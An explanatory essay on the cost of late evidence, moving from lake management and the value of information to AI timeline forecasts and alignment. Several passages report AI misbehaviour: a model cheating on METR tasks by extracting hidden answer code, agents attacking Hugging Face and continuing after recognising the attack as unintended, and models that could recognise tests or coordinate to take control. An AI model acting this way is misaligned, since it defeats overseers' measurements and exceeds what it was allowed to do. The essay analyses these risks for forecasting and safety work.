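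Biggs and her colleagues then looked at what the managers could have observed. Near a threshold, a system often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which can make fish numbers vary more widely (rising variance) and make each measurement more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation). Both had attracted attention as possible early warnings, but in the model they appeared strongly only once the shift had begun. That was early enough to save the lake from overfishing if managers responded at once, but at least 45 years too late to save it from habitat loss.

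Carpenter said in Environmental Protection's *Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?* (2009) that the warnings could avert damage if "policy interventions can be swift", but not if there were delays. The paper suggests that governments could respond faster, and that researchers could look for a critical level of an indicator at which managers should act, instead of waiting for a visible increase. Landscape Partnership's copy of the abstract mentions a new indicator for identifying that level, based on how variation divides between slow and fast fluctuations. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's account of the study, *Turning back from the brink* (2010), advises against trial-and-error management that waits for signs of environmental damage before acting.

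The figures of 10 and 45 years apply to this model, and they would differ for a lake with faster-growing fish or trees. A threshold may also be less final than it seems. *The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) simulates lake pollution and people's responses to it, and argues that a regime shift is more like a slippery slope, which people can manage and even reverse. But slow policymaking and implementation can greatly lengthen a lake's recovery. In that case the deadline is gradual, and a late response delays recovery by years but doesn't rule it out.

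### The value of information

Managers who want to respond sooner could spend money on better indicators, faster procedures or ways of slowing the damage. To compare these, they need to know what an earlier answer would be worth. The *value of information* is how much better a person expects a decision to turn out with a piece of evidence than without it. For perfect information, *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* defines it as "the difference between the pay-off with perfect and current information".

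Consider a project that gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 200 with probability 0.4. Declining it yields 0. Without further evidence, the project has an expected value of

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20,

so the planner should decline. If she could learn the truth first, she would go ahead only in the good case and could expect 0.6 × 100 = 60. Perfect information is therefore worth 60 to her, provided that it comes in time.

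I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a rational person's expected utility. Let e stand for the possible results of an observation and a for the available actions. Then

Σ P(e) max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max Σ P(e) E[U(a) | e],

where each sum is over the results and each maximum is over the actions. On the left, she sees the result and then chooses the best action for it. On the right, she chooses one action for every possible result, which is what she has to do without the observation. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always ignore the result and take the same action anyway. It is larger whenever some possible result would give her a strictly better option than the one she would otherwise choose.

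*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions the theorem needs. The decision-maker's choice of action must not change the probabilities of the facts she is trying to learn. She must also be dynamically consistent, meaning she will later act on the evidence as she now thinks best. An official who knows that one alarming result would make her panic might do better not to see it. The decision-maker's starting probabilities must also obey the standard rules of probability, and the theorem can fail if they are imprecise.

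Other people's reactions can also make information harmful, as Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. If everyone learned who would fall ill before anyone bought insurance, the healthy would have no reason to buy it and insurers would refuse the sick, so people could no longer share the risk.

The most important condition of Good's theorem here is that the evidence must be free. A planner may pay nothing for a measurement and still lose her project while she waits for it. The theorem implies that she should look at any free evidence she can have before choosing, but not that she should put off choosing until more arrives.

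### A race between the answer and the deadline

The price of late evidence depends on how likely it is to arrive in time. Suppose that the planner doesn't know when the answer will come or when the window will close. In any short period, the answer arrives at a constant rate λ and the window closes at a constant rate δ, and the two are independent. The mean evidence time is then 1/λ and the mean window is 1/δ. If the answer arrives at time t, she can use it only if the window stays open until t + L, which has probability e^(−δ(t + L)). Averaging over all possible arrival times gives

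P(in time) = ∫ λe^(−λt) e^(−δ(t + L)) dt = e^(−δL) · λ/(λ + δ).

With a mean evidence time of 6 years, a mean window of 3 years and no lead time, the chance that the evidence arrives before the window closes is 1/3. If the window closes first, she loses the project and gets 0, the same as if she had declined it. The prospect of perfect information is therefore worth 60 × 1/3 = 20. A lead time of one year reduces this to about 14.

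| Situation | Mean evidence time | Mean window | Value with no lead time | Value with a one-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 years | 3 years | 20 | 14.3 |
| Evidence arrives twice as fast | 3 years | 3 years | 30 | 21.5 |
| Window lasts twice as long | 6 years | 6 years | 30 | 25.4 |
| Everything happens twice as fast | 3 years | 1.5 years | 20 | 10.3 |

With no lead time, halving the evidence time is as good as doubling the window, for example with a pause. With a one-year lead time, doubling the window is better because it also leaves more time to act on the answer. Even if the answer arrived immediately, its expected value would be only about 43 of the possible 60, since the window might close during the year she needed to act.

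In the last row of the table, the same process speeds up both the evidence and the deadline. This could happen when a company deploys a technology faster, which reveals its harms sooner but also makes people depend on it sooner. With no lead time, the value stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. But if the government still needs a year to respond, the value falls from 14.3 to 10.3.

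The formula also covers one kind of gradual deadline. Suppose the window never closes suddenly, but the value of making the right choice shrinks by about 28 per cent a year, a continuous rate of 1/3. The expected value is again 20 with no lead time and 14.3 with a lead time of one year. A fixed deadline gives different results. If the planner knew the window would close after exactly 3 years, the chance of an answer in time would be 1 − e^(−3/6), or 39 per cent, and the value would be about 24. If the answer were also certain to take exactly 6 years, it would be worth nothing. With an unknown deadline averaging 3 years, there would still be a 14 per cent chance of using that answer.

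So far the planner has lost nothing by waiting, because a missed deadline left her with the same 0 as declining. The result changes if the project will go ahead by default unless she cancels it before the window closes. She can cancel now and get 0, or wait for the answer and risk being stuck with a project that has an expected value of −20. With no lead time, waiting is worth

1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 20 ≈ 6.7,

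so she should wait. With a one-year lead time, the chance of being in time falls to 24 per cent and the value of waiting to about −0.9, so she should cancel now. The facts about the project are the same in both cases, but one extra year of administration reverses the decision.

Evidence that comes too late for one decision may still help with similar ones later. Managers who learn why one lake collapsed, for example, can protect others. Late evidence has no such value for a global lock-in, or for a technology that has to work on its first critical try.

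### The value of keeping an option open

The project in the example looked bad at first, so the planner had little to lose by waiting. Her choice is harder if the project looks good. If the probability of success is 0.8 instead of 0.6, going ahead now has an expected value of 40 and declining still yields 0, so a simple comparison would favour going ahead.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showed that this comparison leaves out a loss when the project is irreversible. Going ahead also gives up the chance to use what the planner would have learned by waiting. Engineers who leave a valley alone now can still flood it in ten years, but they can't easily restore it once it's flooded. Economists call the extra value of postponing that comes from expected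 learning *quasi-option value*.

If the answer is certain to arrive in time and waiting has no other drawback, postponing the project is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. Going ahead now is worth 40, so the quasi-option value is the difference, 40. If the answer has only a one-third chance of arriving before the window closes, postponing is worth about 27 and the planner should go ahead. The two options are worth the same when the chance is one half.

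Quasi-option value therefore supports waiting only if the planner can learn by waiting and the answer is likely enough to arrive in time. If evidence came only from building the project, as in Gans's model of AI adoption, the planner would learn nothing by postponing it.

### Patients who can't wait for the trial

Health economists measure the loss from late evidence by counting the patients it comes too late to help. A clinical trial can improve treatment only for patients treated after it reports. Earlier calculations of a trial's value had often subtracted only its participants from the number of patients who could benefit. In *Time and Expected Value of Sample Information Wait for No Patient* (2008), Simon Eckermann and Andrew Willan argued that analysts should also subtract everyone treated outside the trial during recruitment, follow-up and analysis.

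Waiting for a trial's results can greatly reduce the number of patients they can help. Suppose that 20,000 people a year need a treatment and that doctors will replace it with something new after ten years. A trial of 1,000 patients recruits 500 a year, follows them for two years and takes six months to analyse. It reports after four and a half years, leaving 110,000 patients who could benefit, rather than the 199,000 we would get by subtracting only its participants. A trial twice as large would give a more precise answer but take two years longer, leaving only 70,000. To be worth the extra delay, it would have to raise the expected benefit per patient by more than 57 per cent, even before counting its additional cost.

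*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* allowed for such delays when it estimated the value of proposed cancer trials. It counted the time for recruitment and follow-up, and assumed that each trial's results would stay relevant for ten years. The length of that period can greatly change the estimate. *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss* put the maximum value of a further trial at between £37 million and £170 million, if the health service would pay £20,000 to £30,000 for an extra year of healthy life. When it assumed that the results would be useful for only two years, the value fell to between £8 million and £36 million. Even that range may be too high, because a trial that took two years to report would then be worth nothing.

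Waiting for evidence can also do harm. In chemical safety, for example, people may remain exposed to a chemical until a regulator has the results of toxicity tests. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* therefore accounts for the cost of delay and calculates the value of delayed test results separately from the value of immediate, perfect information.

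### When to stop waiting

Further waiting is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the choice exceeds the cost of the wait, including the risk that the choice will close. When evidence accumulates gradually, each new observation usually adds less than the one before. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, calculated how much less for a choice between a known reward and an uncertain one. If each observation of the uncertain reward has a typical error of σ, then after j observations the next one can improve the expected result by at most

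σ/√(2πj(j + 1)).

It improves the result by this much only if the two rewards currently look equally good. Suppose that σ is 50, that one observation arrives each year, and that a year's wait costs 2. The tenth observation could be worth up to 2.1, but the eleventh at most 1.9. So a decision-maker who can claim either reward at no further cost should never wait for the eleventh, whatever the first ten have shown. She should often stop sooner, because the limit assumes that the two rewards look equally good. Wang and colleagues also derive a version of the limit that allows for the cost of carrying out the decision.

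When the answer arrives all at once, as in the race, the planner can compare the chance of getting it with the chance of losing the project. For the 80 per cent project with no lead time, an answer would raise the expected value from 40 to 80, a gain of 40. If the window closed first, she would lose the 40 she could have had by going ahead. Because the gain and the loss are equal, waiting is worthwhile as long as the answer is more likely to arrive in the next short period than the window is to close. Any other loss from waiting would have to be subtracted from the gain.

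If both rates are known and constant, this comparison never changes, so she should either go ahead immediately or wait until the answer arrives or the window closes. In practice, a long silence often suggests that the answer will be slow. Suppose she thinks the mean time for the evidence to arrive is equally likely to be 2 years or 20, and that the window closes at a rate of 0.15 a year. At first, she expects the answer to arrive at a rate of about 0.28 a year, so she should wait. But the longer she hears nothing, the more likely the mean is to be 20 years. After about 2.8 years, the expected rate has fallen to 0.15, and she should go ahead without the answer.

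## AI timelines: a date that is confirmed only on arrival

AI *timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as writing software without human help or doing every kind of office work. In learning theory, the claim "AI will reach level X" is called verifiable, like "some raven is not black". Reaching X would confirm the claim and settle the date, but no number of years without X can disprove it. Adding a deadline makes the claim decidable, though we might not know whether "AI will reach level X before 2035" is true until the end of 2034.

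Confirmation on arrival is little help to people who have to prepare. A government may need years to train inspectors, write rules and protect data centres from theft. If these measures have to be in place when the AI system arrives, the date is confirmed only on the day they are due.

### Quiet years

Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about when X will arrive. On the fast hypothesis, X has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already. On the slow one, the chance is 3 per cent. After n years without X, the probability of the fast hypothesis is

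0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 0.97ⁿ).

| Years without X | Probability of the fast hypothesis | Chance that X arrives in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 36% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 28% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 5.2% |

Each year without X multiplies the odds of the fast hypothesis by about 0.82. The arrival of X multiplies them by 0.20/0.03, or nearly 7, but by then there is no time left to prepare. Until then, the evidence favours the slow hypothesis even if the fast one is true. If the fast hypothesis is true, there is still a 33 per cent chance of five years without X, after which a careful observer would be less worried than she was at the start.

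If preparation takes four years, a government that starts now has a 35 per cent chance that X will arrive before it is ready. If it first waits five years to see which hypothesis looks better, the chance, also calculated as of today, is 55 per cent.

An observation that distinguished the hypotheses before X arrived would change this. If a precursor had an 80 per cent chance of appearing within two years on the fast hypothesis and a 20 per cent chance on the slow one, its appearance would raise the probability of the fast hypothesis from 50 to 80 per cent, and its absence after two years would lower it to 20. The absence of X alone would take about seven years to lower the probability that far, and could never raise it.

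### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people shouldn't expect a clear signal of this kind. He began with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. 75 per cent of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when two other people in the room, both working for the experimenters, ignored it.

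Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm not only provides evidence of a fire but also lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no equivalent for AGI, because people could explain away each advance and even the inventors of a technology may think it is decades off. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

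Yudkowsky also described a conference panel whose members had said confidently that AGI was far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. He took this as a sign that they had no detailed picture of the near future on which to base their confidence about the distant future.

Useful evidence could appear well before AGI and still not be an alarm in his sense, because it might not produce agreement. By late 2026, people had enough data to examine both possibilities.

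### METR's time horizon

The best-known candidate for an early signal comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

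1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it, and models usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR hires are new to each task, so two hours of their work is closer to two hours from a freelancer than from someone who knows the project.

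*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster rate at a doubling every four months. It also extended the analysis to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends there, though at very different absolute levels. After adding more long tasks to the test, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

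These trends did allow a rough forecast. From o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of seven months implies a horizon of about 10 hours by September 2026, and a doubling time of four months implies about 35. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that September. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that models including Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. Still, the faster trend was about right and the slower one was off by only a factor of four, though nobody could tell in 2025 which of the two would hold.

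Ryan Greenblatt was one of two forecasters who checked their expectations against the measure as new results came in. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. That month, Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had instead been doubling about every 135 days, faster than before but without any very large jump. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The fast hypothesis became less likely because a precursor failed to appear, and this took months to find out rather than the seven years in the example.

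The next surprise was in the opposite direction. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

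### The end of the scale

By then the measure was becoming hard to interpret. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bracket its ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had little basis for an upper limit, and Lee couldn't tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. Cotra adds that METR more often had to guess how long people would take on the longest tasks.

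In May METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks could not give reliable readings above that level. The following month METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into another problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

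| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't regard any of these figures as robust, so the measurement meant to give early warning had stopped working just as models got closer to the levels people wanted warning about. METR still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

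METR has since tried to extend it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

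METR is also developing a different indicator, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a first trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The scale has room for higher scores, but METR has used it on only one task and is very unsure how much human work each improvement requires.

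### From a trend to a date

Even with a longer scale, forecasters would still have to turn a horizon into a date for X. A horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is 5.6 doublings from the 40 hours of September 2026. It would arrive around May 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or around the end of 2029 at seven months. But nobody knows whether a model with a 2,000-hour horizon could run a research project.

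The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, faced this problem when it tried to predict when an *Automated Coder* would arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call it a huge weakness of the time-horizon method that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

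Critics doubt that the horizon is a good measure of general ability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar, since unreliability is the main weakness of these systems, and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are artificial and that METR based its human completion times on a very small, biased sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work. Exaggerating every horizon by the same factor would shift the whole curve without changing its growth rate, so these objections most weaken forecasts that treat a particular horizon as equivalent to a human job. They would also undermine the trend if models were improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

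AI companies have begun to publish relevant data on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These figures imply a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours at most on OpenAI's real research tasks, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

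The gap is wider at a higher standard of reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that extrapolations of METR's chart are too high by factors of 41 and 33. He grants that exponential growth can close such gaps, and even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. His more important claim is that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied. But success on the longer tasks rose quickly over much the same months, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on the success rate chosen.

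### A measurement from inside a company

METR obtained more direct evidence between August and October 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times and its rough guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR cautions that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks, so it could overstate real progress. It also cautions that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

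Few outsiders can check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration shows clearly only when the data include models the company hasn't released. People outside a company may therefore learn about a development months after people inside it, and have less time to respond.

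Even arrival can be hard to confirm. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when its progress is twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic said it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the policy alongside METR's assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. She wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted parts.

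### Forecasts of different things

The assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within days. In August its model, even with its most aggressive settings, had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that this has happened. They forecast the arrival of a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which they describe as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In November everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

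Other forecasts published in 2026 look much more cautious, partly because they predict different things. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two questions about general AI, each with a list of tests that a single system has to pass.

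| Forecast | What has to arrive | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
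| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a conversation test, two academic tests and a video-game test | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI, which passes harder tests, including assembling a model car with a robot | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median expert) |

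The forecast dates depend on their conditions as well as their definitions. The institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100, and the date of 2050 applies only if that happens. Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The AI Futures Project leaves out deliberate slowdowns by governments or companies, while Metaculus users have to allow for them. The robot test could also delay the second Metaculus date even if AI had already taken over office work.

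Definitions can't explain the whole gap between the predictions, though. The institute's standard is close to the AI Futures Project's second one, yet their predictions are more than twenty years apart. The experts answered before METR's assessment, so some of them may have changed their minds since.

People who have seen the assessment also disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam thinks that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Within the AI Futures Project, extrapolating the speed-up that employees reported gave a date of mid-2028, while the group's model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, gave a median of February 2027. The model includes AI speeding up its own development, which the extrapolation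 leaves out. More data about the present will not by itself settle how strong that feedback will become.

So far, Yudkowsky has been closer to right about the alarm than about the evidence. Measurements separated some hypotheses well before AGI and moved forecasts in both directions, but they didn't produce the agreement that makes it easy to act. He had also complained that people can't say what AI will do in two years, and he made a similar point more recently, when OpenAI published a graph of how well its models predict text. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

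### Questions with an answer next year

Narrower questions can avoid some of these problems. "When will AI automate research?" may have no agreed answer until it has happened, but "Will agents complete half of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks by October 2027?" will have one on a known date if OpenAI keeps publishing comparable figures. Agents completed 35 per cent of these tasks in October 2026. They succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A company deciding whether to teach more people to monitor training runs may already have most of the evidence it needs.

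Questions that can be settled sooner help with the larger question only if the rival hypotheses predict different answers to them. The 1.7-fold acceleration was informative because the AI Futures Project's model had given it a very low probability. Another useful question may be whether METR's staff will find any AI-designed evaluation useful in a year's time. Someone who thinks judgement is the main remaining obstacle should expect that they won't, while a forecast of fully automated research in 2027 implies that they probably will.

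Even a good early answer may leave little time to act. The AI Futures Project published its new forecast on 10 November 2026, less than fourteen months before the end of 2027. If the forecast is right, a government that could draft emergency reporting rules in six months might still finish in time. One that needed three years to build an inspectorate would have had to start before METR's investigation began, unless a pause delayed the deadline. For that government, it makes little difference whether the chance of arrival in 2027 is 35 or 65 per cent.

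## Alignment methods whose limits show only near dangerous capability

People will know when very capable AI has arrived, but they may take longer to find out whether their alignment methods work on it. If the methods fail, the harm could be irreversible.

Researchers devise an alignment method, such as rewarding a model for honest answers, and try it on a model too weak to cause a disaster. They find and correct faults, and the next few models behave well. Companies keep using the method as models become more capable. Once a model is capable of catastrophic harm, people's safety depends on the method instead of on the model's weakness. If the method has a flaw that appears only at that level of ability, earlier tests will not have shown it.

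If an alignment method's limits show only near dangerous capability, the decisive evidence about it would arrive only when the decision is due, as with the old dam that only a record flood can test. Until then, people have only indirect evidence from weaker systems.

### The first critical try

People who worry about this often say that humanity has to get alignment right on the *first critical try*. In the broadest sense, someone makes a critical try whenever they act on an assumption that would be disastrous if false. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could be deadly, but people don't worry about it because the water is almost certainly safe. A critical try is frightening only if the assumption has a real chance of being false.

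In AI, the phrase usually refers to the first time a system could take control from humanity if it tried. Until then, people are safe because any attempt would fail, but afterwards their safety depends on the system not trying.

Several systems could also reach this point together. They might be able to take control by cooperating, or many of them might seek power separately within a few weeks and overwhelm people's ability to respond. If the same failures were spread over years, people would have more chance to deal with each before the next. Governments and companies might keep any single system from becoming strong enough to take control by keeping the rest of the world powerful. Doing the same for a group of systems is harder, because people may need some AI systems to guard against others, and those systems could join the group.

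People can still learn something beforehand by experimenting on weaker systems, and they might catch one trying to seize power and failing. They can also learn from failures in the real world. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, which METR called a misalignment incident. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts METR's finding that the agents recognised the attack as unintended but carried on. The damage was limited enough for people to study the incident. Engineers have also succeeded at difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by practising under safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. The worry is that no safe conditions will be similar enough to those in which an AI could do serious harm.

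People may not know when the critical try is happening. A system's chance of taking control would probably rise gradually from one generation to the next, so no particular release need mark the change. Nor would one success be the end of the matter, because a more powerful system would probably follow. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for the cumulative risk. If each try has a probability p of permanent loss of control, and a new try comes every τ years, the chance of keeping control for t years is

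(1 − p)^(t/τ).

With a 5 per cent risk per try and one try a year, that chance falls to one half after about 13.5 years. The formula assumes the risk stays constant, but better methods could lower it and stronger systems could raise it.

### How much carries over

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that people may not learn enough about alignment from experiments on weaker AI. Critics have often taken him to mean that such experiments teach nothing about alignment, which he denies.

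One of his examples is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had launched earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and understood the relevant physics. The best explanation is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's earlier experience probably kept the probe from failing sooner, but it didn't prevent this failure.

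Yudkowsky thinks the step from today's AI to one that could kill everyone is much larger than the step from a test chamber to space. He adds that better experiments can't remove the most important difference, because people can only survive an experiment in which the AI is unable to take over, and a capable AI may work out whether it is in that position. He compares this with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, when a thief who thinks ahead would repay the ten. AI developers also understand what happens inside their models far less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

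Several commenters on the post agreed that there would be critical tries but expected more of the lessons from weaker AI to carry over to them. The alignment researcher Sam Marks thinks that each new level of AI ability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker AI can substantially reduce that chance. People can study alignment in weaker systems and use those systems to strengthen the world's defences and do some of the alignment research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time and how closely the systems resemble their successors. Marks complains that Yudkowsky often describes ways such preparation could fail but seldom addresses the best reasons to expect it to work.

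Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, had criticised Yudkowsky's earlier writing on similar grounds. According to others in the discussion, he objected that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn almost nothing about it beforehand. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Another commenter pointed out that forecasters can usually learn something from similar past cases, so anyone who expects one future step to differ from all the earlier ones needs an argument for it. Yudkowsky's comparison with the ten-dollar loan is such an argument, but it doesn't show how often an AI would behave like the thief.

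The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of what is learned from weaker systems applies to dangerous ones. Historical analogies can't settle this, since the Moon landing and the Mars Observer suggest different answers.

Researchers could measure part of it by developing a method on one generation of models, recording how well they expect it to work on the next two or three, and comparing the results with the prediction. They could also count how many faults in the later models they had foreseen. To test Yudkowsky's argument, they would have to vary the model's situation as well as its ability, for instance by giving it reason to believe that its actions had real effects and that nobody was watching. Marks's view would gain support if methods kept working across larger and larger differences in ability and situation, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky's.

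Such a record would grow slowly, because each new generation adds only one transition. If a method survived five transitions, each with the same independent chance of breaking it, that chance could still be as high as 45 per cent by the calculation behind the 3/n rule. The last transition, to a system that could take control, would also remain untested.

### Too little evidence, or the wrong kind

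An oversight method meant to keep a model within its instructions might succeed in tests 95 per cent of the time on the first generation of models, 93 per cent on the second and 91 per cent on the third. A company might then want to know whether the method will work on the sixth generation. If the success rate keeps falling by two points each generation, it will be 85 per cent.

The company may have too few results. With 100 tests per generation, a straight line through the three success rates could put the sixth generation's rate anywhere from about 70 to 100 per cent. With 10,000 tests per generation, the range narrows to between 83.5 and 86.5 per cent. The company can solve this problem by spending time and money on more tests.

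But the straight line could also be wrong. Models might begin to recognise tests at the fifth generation, and a model with harmful aims could then behave well during tests and badly the rest of the time. The method's success rate in real use might then fall to, say, 20 per cent.

| Generation | Success in tests so far | Success in use if the decline is steady | Success in use if models recognise tests from the fifth generation |
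|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 3 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 4 | Not yet tested | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | Not yet tested | 87% | 20% |
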